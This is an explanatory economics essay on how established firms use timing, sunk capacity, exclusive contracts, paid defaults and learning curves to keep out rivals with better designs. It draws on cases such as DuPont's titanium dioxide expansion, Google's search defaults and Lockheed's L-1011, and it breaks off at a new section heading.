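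*Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"* (Scott, 2001) argues that gradual modernization was also blocked because the parts of the system had to fit together. A railway that replaced a few small wagons with large ones saved little, because its yards and sidings still had to handle the remaining small ones. A colliery replacing a worn-out wagon therefore had good reason to buy another small one. A design can thus stay in use after every machine first built to it is gone. None of the early nineteenth century's track or rolling stock is still in use, as Puffert notes, yet more than half of the world's railway routes keep a track width that goes back to horse-drawn coal carts.

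The government nationalized the railways and collieries after the Second World War. British Railways went on carrying most coal in 16-ton wagons, partly because its customers' sidings and loading equipment suited wagons of that size. Trains of much larger hopper wagons arrived only in the 1960s, so Puffert's claim that the remedy came quickly after nationalization is probably too simple. Common ownership removed the problem of compensation, but someone still had to rebuild the equipment at both ends of the line.

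The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis consider an outcome meaningfully inefficient only if the benefit of fixing it exceeds the full cost, including the cost of changing the law. Puffert points out that Scott did not estimate that cost. The case still shows that Salter's rule is reliable only when a single owner can replace one machine at a time. Cheap wagons would not have been enough without cheap sidings and loaders.

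### When an entrant gains by waiting

In the race, every month of delay makes B's task harder. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical study in *Management Science*, finds that delay can sometimes help an entrant by deterring the incumbent from switching to the entrant's technology. In its model, an incumbent sells a product based on an old technology, and an entrant decides when to enter with a new one. The incumbent can then keep the old technology or pay a fixed cost to switch.

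Products improve through general progress, which advances each technology at its own rate no matter who uses it, and through what each firm learns by working with its own technology. An incumbent that switches gives up what it has learned about the old technology and starts learning about the new one later than the entrant did, so it never fully catches up. Customers choose between the two products based on current quality and their own tastes.

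The best time to enter depends on whether the new technology gains on the old one faster than the incumbent learns. Suppose A's experience adds 2 points a year to the quality of its robot, while general progress improves the new technology by 1 point a year more than the old. Each year B waits, A would lose 1 more point of quality by switching. A may switch immediately and compete with B on the new technology if B enters early, but it will never switch if B waits until A has too much invested in the old one.

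When general progress favors the new technology by 4 points a year, the result reverses. A's sacrifice now shrinks by 2 points each year, so if B enters late, A is ready to copy it. B does better to enter early, while A still earns well from the old technology, and build experience that A lacks. A may then switch late or not at all. An entrant facing high entry costs may still wait for the new technology to mature.

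The incumbent's switching cost matters too, and its effect is not a simple one. *Disruptive Timing* works through three cases that differ only in this cost, measured in the model's own units:

- At a cost of 0.2, the entrant enters immediately, the incumbent switches immediately, and they share the market.
- At a cost of 1, the entrant waits for 1.21 units of time, and the incumbent never switches.
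- At a cost of 1.5, the entrant again enters immediately, because the incumbent would not switch in any case.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile when the incumbent could switch but can still be discouraged from switching. The model also implies that an incumbent is more threatened by a new technology that improves at a moderate pace than by one that improves very quickly, because a moderate pace gives it reasons to keep its existing technology for years. If the new technology improves too slowly, though, the entrant gains some customers at first and later loses them all. An early rise in B's market share is thus weak evidence that B will win.

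*Disruptive Timing* gives a possible real case of useful delay among the companies that speed up websites by storing copies of their content around the world. Akamai, founded in 1998, built its network on specialized hardware. Cloudflare entered with software running on ordinary machines, more than ten years after that approach had become well known. Akamai still had not switched to it by 2025. The study acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell whether Cloudflare delayed on purpose. The case fits the model, but Akamai might have kept its hardware no matter when Cloudflare entered.

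Samsung took the opposite approach with folding phones. It began selling them in 2019, when the technology was still weak, and lost money on the first generation. By 2025 it had reached the seventh generation, and Apple had not yet released a folding phone. Apple may have doubted that enough people wanted one, so its absence does not show that Samsung's early start kept it out.

The advice to wait also depends on an assumption that does not suit warehouse robots. In *Disruptive Timing*, customers choose again at every moment, so the incumbent's past sales do not reduce later demand. This is roughly true of a service that a website can cancel, but a warehouse that bought a robot last month may not want another for ten years. In the fast race, six more months of waiting would multiply A's stock by 32. By then, A might have no intention of copying B's design, but hardly anyone might still need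 a robot.

### What the race leaves out

The race model isolates the effect of speed by ignoring almost everything else about a market. It leaves out most of the forces listed in the first section, such as A's savings from experience, its customers' switching costs and its hold on scarce parts. Several other omissions could also change the winner:

- **B may start with more than one robot.** A has 1,024 robots when B launches in the fast race. An established manufacturer that could deliver 1,024 in its first batch would draw level on its first day.
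- **Growth usually slows before the market is full.** The keenest buyers come first, and later ones take longer to persuade. If A runs short of willing buyers while much of the market is still open, B has more time.
- **The market may grow.** Cheaper robots attract businesses that could not afford one before, and a better robot may do jobs that A's cannot. In either case B finds buyers whom A has not already supplied.
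- **Buyers may look ahead.** A warehouse that expects B's robot next year may put off buying A's, which slows A down before B has sold anything. Waiting makes less sense when A's robot is cheap enough to use for a year and throw away.
- **A third firm may arrive.** While B is overtaking A, firm C may be finishing a better design still, and B then becomes the early entrant with a stock to defend.

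## Capacity, contracts and defaults that keep rivals out

We assumed in the race between A and B that B could sell as many robots as it could build. A can use its head start to prevent that by building so much capacity that B would lose money by entering, signing up buyers before B arrives, or paying to be the default supplier. A good enough rival can overcome each of these barriers, but how good it has to be varies a great deal.

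### When a threat to flood the market is credible

Suppose A threatens to flood the market with robots if B enters, driving the price below B's costs. If B believes this, it stays out and A never has to act. But once B has built its factory, flooding the market would hurt A too, and A would usually earn more by producing less and sharing the market. If B foresees this, it ignores the threat.

Early theories of entry assumed that an established firm would keep its output unchanged whatever happened, as the leader does in Stackelberg's model. Michael Spence proposed in 1977 that the firm could make its threat to rivals believable by building spare capacity to use if one entered. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1980) examined what the firm would do with that capacity after entry. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain that Spence's result depended on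 a threat the firm would not carry out. Capacity deters a rival only if the firm would still want to use it once the rival is in the market.

Suppose the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. A pays 20 for each unit of capacity, which it can't recover, and can then use that capacity at no further cost. B pays a fixed 400 to enter and then 20 for each unit it makes.

If A produces 40 units, B does best by producing 20. The price is then 40, so B earns 20 on each of its 20 units, or 400, which exactly covers its fixed cost. If A produces any more, B loses money. So 40 units are enough to keep B out, assuming B stays out when it can only break even.

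A's threat to keep producing 40 units after entry is credible because the cost of its capacity is sunk, so A would choose the output that brings in the most revenue. With B producing 20, A takes in 1,600 by selling 40 units at 40, and slightly less by selling 39 or 41. If A could sell its capacity back for 20 a unit, it would cut its output to about 27 after entry. B would also produce about 27 and earn about 711, well above its fixed cost, so it would enter.

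A would also choose an output of 40 if it had no possible rival, since that is the most profitable output for a monopolist with these costs. So nobody could tell from the size of A's factory whether A meant to keep anyone out.

Now suppose B has a better design that costs only 10 a unit. (A robot worth 10 more to every buyer would have the same effect.) A would have to produce 50 units to keep B out. But if B entered, A would earn most by producing only about 37, and B would produce about 27 and make a profit of about 311 after its fixed cost. B enters even if A builds capacity for 50, because B can see that A would leave about 13 units of it idle.

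How much better B's design must be depends on the fixed cost of entry:

| B's unit cost | B's fixed cost | Output needed to keep B out | Output A would keep up after entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 40 | 40 | B stays out |
| 10 | 400 | 50 | about 37 | B enters |
| 10 | 900 | 30 | about 37 | B stays out |

With a fixed cost of 400, B enters if its unit cost is below 20. With a fixed cost of 900, B would need a unit cost below 5, so it stays out even though its robots cost half as much to make as A's. If A once paid the same 900 to get started, B's design is the better one, and A's sunk capacity has kept it out of the market.

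Cheaper capacity weakens this kind of deterrence, because A's advantage is that it has already paid for its capacity and B has not. If capacity falls to 5 a unit for both firms and B's fixed cost is 400, B enters and makes a profit of 500 even with a design no better than A's. Faster construction may also help B. In the model in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Deneckere and Faith, 2000), some of the deterrence arises because firms need time to build.

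In the example, A gains nothing by building capacity that it would leave idle, but researchers later found exceptions in other models. Deneckere and Faith found that when firms choose their capacities and then compete on price, the first firm may hold idle capacity while keeping its rival out. Robles (2000), in *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*, found another exception in growing markets. A factory that is too large for this year's demand may be the right size for next year's, so B has more reason to believe that A will use it.

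### DuPont and titanium dioxide

The standard real-world example is titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, paper and plastics. In 1984, the economist Pankaj Ghemawat studied DuPont's expansion in that industry, and the lecture slides *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* give the figures.

Around 1970 Australia restricted the mining of rutile, a high-grade ore, and the price of rutile rose by 70%. New American pollution rules also raised the cost of the older sulfate process. DuPont was the only firm with a chloride process that could use cheap, low-grade ore. DuPont's costs rose by 10%, while costs rose by 20% for firms that used the sulfate process or a chloride process that needed rutile.

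In 1972 DuPont decided to build enough capacity to meet all the growth in demand that it expected over the next decade and more. It planned a 200,000-ton plant at DeLisle, Mississippi, in an industry with a total capacity of 770,000 tons, and aimed to raise its market share from 30% in 1970 to 65% in 1985. By 1975 demand was growing more slowly than DuPont had forecast, and its rivals' sulfate plants were still running because the pollution rules had turned out weaker than expected. An internal task force then compared two strategies:

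- "Maintain" meant expanding only existing plants and aiming for 43% of the market. The task force expected rivals to add 160,000 tons of capacity by 1981.
- "Growth" meant going ahead with DeLisle and aiming for up to 55%. The task force expected rivals to add between 50,000 and 110,000 tons, depending on the version of the plan.

DuPont chose growth. Since it also had the lowest costs, it might have expanded even if it hadn't meant to hold back its rivals. Ghemawat separated the two motives with the task force's forecast that growth would make long-run prices 3% higher, because rivals would have expanded less. With those higher prices, growth was worth more than maintaining if DuPont required a return of less than 19.6% a year on its investments. Without them, the required return had to be below 13.2%. If it was between those figures, growth was the better choice only because of the higher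 prices.

The slides seem too confident in treating this as almost certain because the safest corporate bonds then paid between 7.3% and 8.8%. Investors expect a higher return from a chemical plant than from a safe bond, but the argument works only if DuPont's required return was more than four percentage points above the bond rate.

Ghemawat also modeled why a large firm might outbid a small one for the chance to build the next plant. Industry profits are higher when one firm owns more of the capacity, because that firm has more reason to keep prices up. The large firm therefore gains more from building the plant than the small one does, even if both would run it equally well.

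In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged DuPont with attempting to monopolize the market, but it dismissed the case in 1980. In its opinion (*Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, 1980), the FTC found that DuPont's lower costs, its demand forecasts and the economies of a large plant justified the expansion. It distinguished the case from Spence's theory because DuPont had not built capacity to hold in reserve. It also found no suggestion that DuPont priced below cost.

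The FTC's lawyers argued in part that rivals needed to run large plants to master the low-cost process, and that DuPont's expansion left no room for such plants. The Commission accepted that rivals might have matched DuPont's costs in about ten years, but thought it odd to stop the most efficient producer from competing for new demand so that others could catch up. That view is reasonable if one considers only the processes that existed in 1972, since DuPont had the best one. DuPont may still have prevented a rival from developing a better process later, but no evidence could show what that process would have been.

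### How often firms build to deter entry

DuPont's case appears to be unusual. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) studied 38 chemical products and found that established firms rarely built excess capacity in advance to deter entry. They generally invested much as entrants did. Chemical plants are large, expensive and hard to use for anything else, so if the strategy were common anywhere, we would expect to find it there. The finding does not rule out deterrence by capacity that is fully used, as in the worked example and in what the FTC saw at DuPont.

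Some firms also respond after a rival has entered. *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987), a companion study of 39 chemical products, found that established firms in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer arrived, but held back their own investment to make room when another established firm expanded.

*The Magnesium Industry in Transition* (Lieberman, 2000) describes how Dow Chemical skillfully used idle capacity that it could get cheaply. Dow never built idle capacity when it had to pay the full cost, but it was the sole bidder for an efficient magnesium plant that the US government had built in the Second World War. When other firms began planning to enter in the 1960s, Dow announced that it was reactivating idle capacity, priced its metal just below a small plant's costs, and promised aluminum companies six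 years of gradual price cuts. Two start-ups entered but ran into technical trouble, a small producer closed, and by the early 1970s Dow was again the only American producer.

Dow then raised its prices and let its plants age. The aluminum company Alcoa opened a magnesium plant in 1976, and in 1990 Norway's Norsk Hydro opened one in Canada that industry experts thought more efficient than Dow's. Dow left the industry in 1998, after lightning and floods damaged its last plant. Its tactics had delayed large-scale entry for perhaps a decade, but they worked only as long as Dow kept them up.

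A firm may also flood the market at a loss, although it would not do so in the simple model. In *Predation and its rate of return*, Genesove and Mullin (2006) compared prices with costs in the American sugar industry between 1887 and 1914 and concluded that the dominant refiner had waged predatory price wars after two major episodes of entry. It did so only when the price wars cost it little relative to the harm they caused. The clearest benefit was that it could then buy its rivals for less, although the price wars may also have discouraged others from adding capacity. In the worked example, B can safely ignore a threat that would cost A money, but a real entrant has to consider that the incumbent may accept losses in order to buy it for less or deter the next entrant.

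### Exclusive contracts

A can also keep B out by signing contracts with buyers in advance. An exclusive contract commits a buyer to A for a period, or makes the buyer pay a penalty for leaving.

Robert Bork and other scholars of the Chicago school objected that buyers would not agree to this unless A paid them, and that A could not afford to. Suppose a buyer has the same demand as in the capacity example and A's cost is 20 a unit. As a monopolist, A charges 60, sells 40 units and earns 1,600. If B enters and competition lowers the price to 20, the buyer takes 80 units and is better off by 2,400. A would therefore have to pay the buyer at least 2,400 to protect a profit of 1,600. On this argument, if buyers sign exclusive contracts, the contracts must have some other benefit, such as giving A a reason to invest in serving them.

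Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton answered in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) that A and the buyer can make the entrant, B, pay. Suppose a warehouse needs one robot, which is worth $100,000 to it and costs A $50,000 to make. Nobody yet knows what B's robot will cost to make, but any figure from zero to $100,000 is equally likely.

Without a contract, B has an even chance of having a lower cost than A. If it does, competition brings the price to about $50,000. Otherwise A charges $100,000. The warehouse therefore gains $25,000 on average.

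A now offers a contract at $75,000 with a cancellation fee of $50,000. The warehouse accepts, since it gains $25,000 for certain. To win the sale, B must charge no more than $25,000, because the warehouse would also owe A the fee. If B's cost is below $25,000, it sells and A collects the fee. If it is between $25,000 and $50,000, B stays out even though its robot is cheaper to make than A's.

A's expected profit rises from $25,000 to $31,250, B's falls from $12,500 to about $3,100, and the warehouse loses nothing. The contract works because B would otherwise have sold its robot for far more than it cost to make, and the fee takes part of that margin. Much as with capacity, the contract keeps out a moderately better design but not a very good one.

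The argument assumes that A and the warehouse stick to the contract. If B offers a robot that costs $40,000, all three could gain by agreeing on a lower fee. Contracts that are easy to renegotiate therefore shut out fewer good designs.

Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley gave a different answer in *Naked Exclusion* (1991), which Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected and extended in 2000. A only needs to sign enough buyers that B cannot cover its fixed cost by selling to the rest.

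Suppose there are ten buyers like the one in the Chicago example. B's robots cost 10 a unit to make, and its fixed cost is 4,500. If B sells at just under 20, it earns about 800 from each buyer that is free to choose it, so it needs at least six free buyers to cover its fixed cost. A can therefore keep B out by signing five of the ten. Even if A pays each of the five the full 2,400, the total of 12,000 is less than the 16,000 monopoly profit it earns from all ten buyers.

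A may be able to pay much less. If it approaches the buyers one at a time, the first buyer knows that A can still sign five of the other nine, and would profit from doing so even at 2,400 each. That buyer would face the monopoly price even if it refused, so it may as well sign for a small discount. The next buyer is in the same position. A can then shut out B at almost no cost, although the buyers together would be much better off if they all refused.

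A's plan depends on B needing many buyers at once. It may fail if one customer is large enough to cover B's fixed cost, if B can make its own offers to buyers before they sign, or if B can start with a small workshop and expand.

Unlike sunk capacity, a contract lasts a fixed number of months or years, so its effect on the race between A and B depends on how fast A can produce. If A's stock of robots doubles every 12 months, a three-year contract covers three doublings. If it doubles every 1.2 months, the same contract covers 30, and A can fill the market long before its buyers are free to leave. Faster production therefore makes a long contract more dangerous to B, unless buyers respond by insisting on shorter ones. Long contracts for scarce inputs, including AI firms' commitments to buy computing power, have the same effect.

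### Defaults in web search

A default is the option people get unless they choose another. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices, even though a default, unlike an exclusive contract, does not forbid anyone to use a rival.

Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, writes that Google entered search in the late 1990s, after AltaVista, HotBot, Lycos and others, and overtook them by offering better results. It now has about 90% of the world market, which raises the question of whether it has since kept its position by other means.

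Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this in an experiment whose results first appeared in 2025. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users through an online survey panel in the spring of 2024 and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and stayed for two months. About 96% of the participants mainly used Google at the start. The researchers randomly divided these Google users into groups:

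- A control group received no encouragement to switch.
- An "active choice" group had to choose a default search engine and received help in setting it.
- A "switch bonus" group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Microsoft's Bing for two weeks. Its members then had to make an active choice.
- A "default change" group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to switch back.

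When Google users had to choose a search engine, only 1.2% picked Bing, so the effort of changing a setting does not explain why most of them stayed with Google.

Trying Bing made much more difference. Of the Google users who were paid $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, 33% stayed with it afterwards without being paid. In a later survey of those who had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Many users had only a weak preference to begin with, since paying them $1 raised Bing's share to 31%. Others strongly preferred Google, since even $25 raised Bing's share only to 74%.

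The default change group showed the effect of inattention. Among those who switched for two days, Bing still had 46% of searches two months later. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those surveyed said they had forgotten to switch back or had not bothered.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate what various policies would do in the American desktop market, treating it as a contest between Google and Bing:

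| Change | Google's share | Gain to users, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | none |
| Users of Google's Chrome browser must choose a search engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users must choose | 74.1% | $0.06 |
| Users are attentive and well informed, and switching is free | 75.8% | $5.92 |
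| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |

About three quarters of users would choose Google even if they were all attentive and knew both products well, so by that measure Google has not shut out a better design. The defaults and users' low opinion of Bing add about 13 percentage points to Google's share. That is less than many of Google's critics suppose, but more than Bing's whole current share of 11%.

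The estimate for shared data is the most surprising, because regulators have often argued that rivals cannot improve without Google's data. The researchers followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how its results improved as more people searched for them. Each doubling in searches raised the share of users who clicked on the top result by about the same small amount. The researchers estimate that access to all of Google's data would raise that share on Bing from 23.5% to 24.8%.

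Users also seemed to care little about modest differences in quality. The extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page for some participants. They rated Bing lower, but its share among them fell by only about 3.4 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The true effect could have been as large as 9 points. The data-sharing estimate stayed small even when the researchers assumed the strongest response to quality that their results allowed, but they call this part of the study more speculative than the rest.

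The experiment studied paid survey takers on desktop computers, who were younger and better educated than the average American. Switching may be harder on phones. The estimates also hold most of each firm's behavior fixed, so they leave out what Bing might spend on improvements if it had twice as many users. Bing is also an established rival with a rich owner. An unknown search engine would be even less familiar to users and might gain more from Google's data, since the first searches for a term improve a search engine's results the most.

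### The remedies against Google

In 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, but he let it keep Chrome and continue paying for default positions. The final remedies limit default agreements to one year.

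The experiment suggests that the data sharing will do little for Bing. The one-year limit lets rivals bid for the defaults every year, which matters more if their products are improving quickly, but Google can still outbid them each time. The states that joined the case object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

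But a ban on payments might not help users. Allcott and colleagues expect that Bing would then become the default, and they estimate that this would leave users worse off by about $73 each a year, because many would be left with a search engine they like less. Browser makers might instead keep Google without being paid, since most of their users prefer it, and market shares would barely change. The court did not order the policy that did best in the estimates, which was a trial period with Bing followed by a choice.

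Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. Google replied in October that it had competed only on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, 2026. In the lower court, they disagree about how to carry out the existing order, which Google says the government is trying to expand.

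## Cost advantages from production experience

A may undersell B even if it has no spare capacity and no contracts with customers, because it has had more practice. Its workers have become quicker, its engineers know which machine settings ruin a part, and fewer of its robots fail inspection.

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft factories needed less labor, material and overhead per plane as they built more planes. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, credits Wright's estimates with making the "20 percent learning curve" standard among engineers. The usual formula is:

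unit cost = *c*₁ × *Q*⁻ᵇ

Here *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *Q* is the number of units made so far, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. Wright's 20% curve is also called an "80% curve", because each doubling of *Q* cuts unit cost to 80% of its previous level. That makes *b* about 0.32, since 2 to the power −0.32 is about 0.8. Because each 20% cut requires doubling *Q*, later cuts take more units, rising from one more unit for the first cut to 512 more for the tenth.

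### Practice against a better design

Suppose A's first robot cost $1 million and A is on an 80% curve. After 1,024 robots, its output has doubled ten times, so its unit cost has fallen to about $107,000, or 0.8¹⁰ (about 11%) of the original.

B's design costs 30% less to make than A's at equal experience, but B has no experience yet, so its first robot costs $700,000. B's cost per robot falls to $107,000 after about 340 robots, a third of the number A has made. If B sells at $107,000 until then, it loses about $17 million. If the price stays there, B earns the money back by about its 1,100th robot.

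These early losses are a fixed cost of entry, like the one in the capacity example. B can overcome them if it has patient investors and enough customers.

But A will probably keep producing in the meantime. If both firms make the same number of robots from now on, B must make about 500 to match A's cost. If A makes twice as many as B, B must make about 1,000. If A always makes more than about three times as many, B never catches up, because it never reaches a third of A's experience.

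If half of what A has learned spills over to B, B starts as though it had already built 512 robots, and its first robot costs less than A's latest one.

| Share of A's experience that B can use | Cost of B's first robot, compared with A's latest | Robots B must make to match A's present cost | B's total loss until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 times as much | 340 | $17 million |
| 10% | 46% more | 236 | $4.4 million |
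| 20% | 17% more | 133 | $1.1 million |
| 30% | 3% more | 31 | $50,000 |
| 50% | 13% less | none | none |

Even a little shared knowledge helps B a great deal, because it spares B the most expensive robots at the top of the curve.

### How much rivals learn from each other

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured spillover in computer memory chips. Early in a chip's production, as much as 90% of a factory's output may be faulty, but the share can fall below 10% as engineers gain experience and adjust the process.

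Irwin and Klenow studied quarterly shipments of seven generations of chips by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, assuming that each firm chose its output in response to its rivals' output. Costs fell by an average of 20% for each doubling of experience. A firm learned a little over three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

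Each firm's rivals together had usually made more than three times as many chips as the firm itself, so it gained more experience from their combined production than from its own. In the robot contest, a spillover of about 30% would leave B almost level with A from the start.

The study does not show how the knowledge spread. Firms may have paid for some of it through joint ventures or by hiring engineers, in which case B would have to pay too. Some knowledge may also be hard to transfer. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that part of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only where they developed it. It also found that costs fell because of deliberate work to improve the process, not simply because firms produced more. B might therefore learn faster than its output suggests if it spends more on that work.

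Experience with one design may also help little with the next. In Irwin and Klenow's data, experience with the previous generation of chips made a noticeable difference in only two of seven cases. Seven firms that had never made the previous generation entered the market with the 64K chip, and five older firms left. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that experience carried over widely between generations of another kind of memory chip, the EPROM.

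Such a break between designs can help or hurt B. If A's experience is useless for B's design, B cannot borrow any of it and must start at the top of its own curve, but A would have to start there too if it copied B. The break helped newcomers in memory chips because each generation lasted only three to five years, so established firms could not rely on cheap production of the old chip for long. A could hold out longer if warehouses would still buy its old robot at $107,000.

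### How much a firm forgets

A firm can also lose what it has learned. Benkard studied Lockheed's labor records for each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about one-sixth as many labor hours as the first. The hours per plane then rose again, reaching a second peak with the 181st plane in 1980. An ordinary experience curve fits the first 112 planes well but not the rest.

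Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed lost some of what it had learned from building earlier planes. Its annual output ranged from four planes to 42. Workers left when production fell, and Lockheed had to train people again when output recovered. A union agreement on seniority made this worse, because filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into new jobs.

Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience each month, so only 61% remained after a year. Lockheed also introduced a model with a shorter fuselage during the period, which shared only about 70% of its production tasks with the old one. Together, forgetting and the new model account for nearly all of the rise in labor hours. Benkard tested several other explanations, including a strike in 1977, and none fit the data as well.

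Forgetting at this rate would limit how far A can get ahead. Suppose A has made ten robots a month for ten years, and B now starts making ten a month. If nobody forgets anything, B needs about five years to build up a third of A's experience. But if A loses 4% of its experience each month, its experience levels off at about 250 robots' worth, where the monthly loss equals the ten robots' worth it adds. B reaches a third of that in about ten months, and would take no longer if A had started fifty years ago.

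Other factories may lose much less of what their workers learn. Lockheed's workers repeated some tasks only rarely, and a single assembly could take four weeks. People have fewer chances to forget in a robot factory that repeats each step every few minutes or keeps much of its knowledge in software.

The evidence from shipbuilding has also changed. During the Second World War, American yards built thousands of cargo ships, called Liberty ships, to a standard design. Argote, Beckman and Epple reported in 1990 that the yards lost what they had learned even faster than Lockheed later did. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives, accounted for changes in what the yards were building, and found that forgetting was much slower than earlier studies had reported and may not have occurred at all.

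### Experience or the passage of time?

The experience curve may not show that experience reduces costs. Cumulative output can only rise, and many costs fall over time for other reasons, such as better machine tools. Suppose a firm's cumulative output doubles every two years, and better tools reduce its costs by 20% every two years. Its costs will lie exactly on an 80% curve even if its workers learn nothing. Lower costs can also increase output, since a product that gets cheaper sells more.

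B can buy the better tools too. If those tools explain the whole fall in A's costs, A gains no advantage from having already built 1,024 robots, and B's better design is cheaper from the first unit.

Irwin and Klenow tried to separate the two causes by adding a time trend to their estimates. The average fall in cost per doubling of experience hardly changed, at 18%, but some individual estimates changed a lot. The estimate for the 1-megabit chip dropped from 18% to about 1%, and the estimate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19% to 32%. The average is therefore more reliable than the estimate for any one generation.

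Wartime production is a better test of whether experience lowers costs, because an army orders what it needs to fight, and its orders depend much less on whether costs have fallen. In estimates from military production during the Second World War, experience accounts for about half of the fall in costs and a trend over time accounts for the rest.

Output per worker in the Liberty shipyards rose quickly while the ships' design stayed the same, which long made them a textbook example of learning. But the yards also kept adding equipment during the war. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Peter Thompson measured that investment and found that it could explain as much as half of the productivity gain that earlier studies had attributed to learning. Although equipment is expensive, B can buy it, unlike the experience A's workers have gained on the job.

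If only half of A's progress (measured in percentage cost cuts) comes from experience and B can get the other half by buying modern equipment, B's first robot costs about twice as much as A's latest, instead of the 6.5 times that a simple reading of the curve suggests. B then matches A's present cost after about 110 robots instead of 340.

### Why firms sell below cost

A firm on an experience curve may have good reason to sell at a loss. Suppose it expects to make three robots, costing $100,000, $80,000 and $70,000, and then another customer asks for one right away. The firm spends $100,000 on that robot, but the next three now cost $80,000, $70,000 and $64,000. Its total cost rises from $250,000 to $314,000, so the extra robot adds only $64,000. If we ignore interest, the firm gains by selling it at any price above that.

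An early sale therefore raises the firm's total cost only by the cost of the last robot it will ever make, because every later robot moves one place down the curve. *The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models competition between firms on such curves and shows that they can have a reason to price below current cost, especially when a product is new. The reason is weaker if knowledge spills over to rivals, because they then get part of the benefit.

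If A expects to have made 4,096 robots by the end, an extra sale now effectively costs it about $69,000, far less than B's present cost of $700,000. But if B also expects to make 4,096, an extra sale effectively costs it only about $48,000, so it can afford to undercut A. The better design should win if B is confident of reaching that scale and can pay for its early losses. If investors expect A to keep the market, though, they may refuse to lend to B, and that refusal would make B fail.

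*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) examines when a small lead grows into dominance. In its model, two firms compete for one buyer after another, and each sale gives the winner experience that lowers its costs. If the firms care very little or very much about future profits, the leader becomes more likely to win the next sale as its lead grows. When they care very little, they set prices by today's costs, and the leader's costs are lower. When they care very much, the leader fights to stay ahead because competition would be most intense if the rival drew level. Between these extremes, a larger lead does not necessarily improve the leader's chances.

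When a lead grows in this way, the firms would earn more if neither could learn, because they lose more by cutting prices to win early sales than learning saves them. Society still gains, because the product becomes cheaper to make.

Forgetting makes the result harder to predict. *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) found that forgetting can make firms cut prices more aggressively and leave one of them more dominant, rather than simply cancelling out learning. This happens because a firm that wins a sale also deprives its rival of the practice it needs to keep its costs down. The same costs and demand can lead either to mild competition or to lasting dominance, depending on how the firms expect each other to behave. So the ten-month catch-up in the earlier example depends on B winning enough sales to produce at A's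 rate.

A leader has a further reason to cut its price if doing so could drive its rival out of the market. Cabral and Riordan (1997) show in *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* that a price below cost would be unreliable evidence of this motive for courts to use. A firm may sell below cost merely to learn, and it may drive out a rival without selling below cost. They conclude that a ban on predatory pricing could help or harm consumers. It might keep B in the market, but it might also stop firms from competing for early buyers with very low prices.

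Lockheed sold the L-1011 for less than its average variable cost for almost all of 14 years, according to *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004). It lost about $2.5 billion on these sales, on top of another $2.5 billion spent on development. The L-1011 competed closely with the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, and neither aircraft gained enough of a lead to drive the other out early.

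Benkard simulated the industry and found that Lockheed's prices were consistent with trying to maximize profit. At each stage, Lockheed had a reasonable chance of future success, and selling more planes would reduce its costs. Its losses could therefore have been a sensible gamble, although the simulation cannot show what its managers were thinking.

The simulation also suggests that capping any one firm's market share would probably have hurt airlines and society as a whole. A cap spreads production over more firms, so each gets less practice. This is an argument for letting a leader grow, but it covers only the cost of making existing designs. A regulator who also wants new designs to enter has to weigh cheaper production now against better products later.

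Steep experience curves tend to concentrate an industry, but they don't always produce a monopoly. If a firm's costs rise sharply when it produces too much in one year, several firms can share the market and all gain experience.

### What faster production does to the contest

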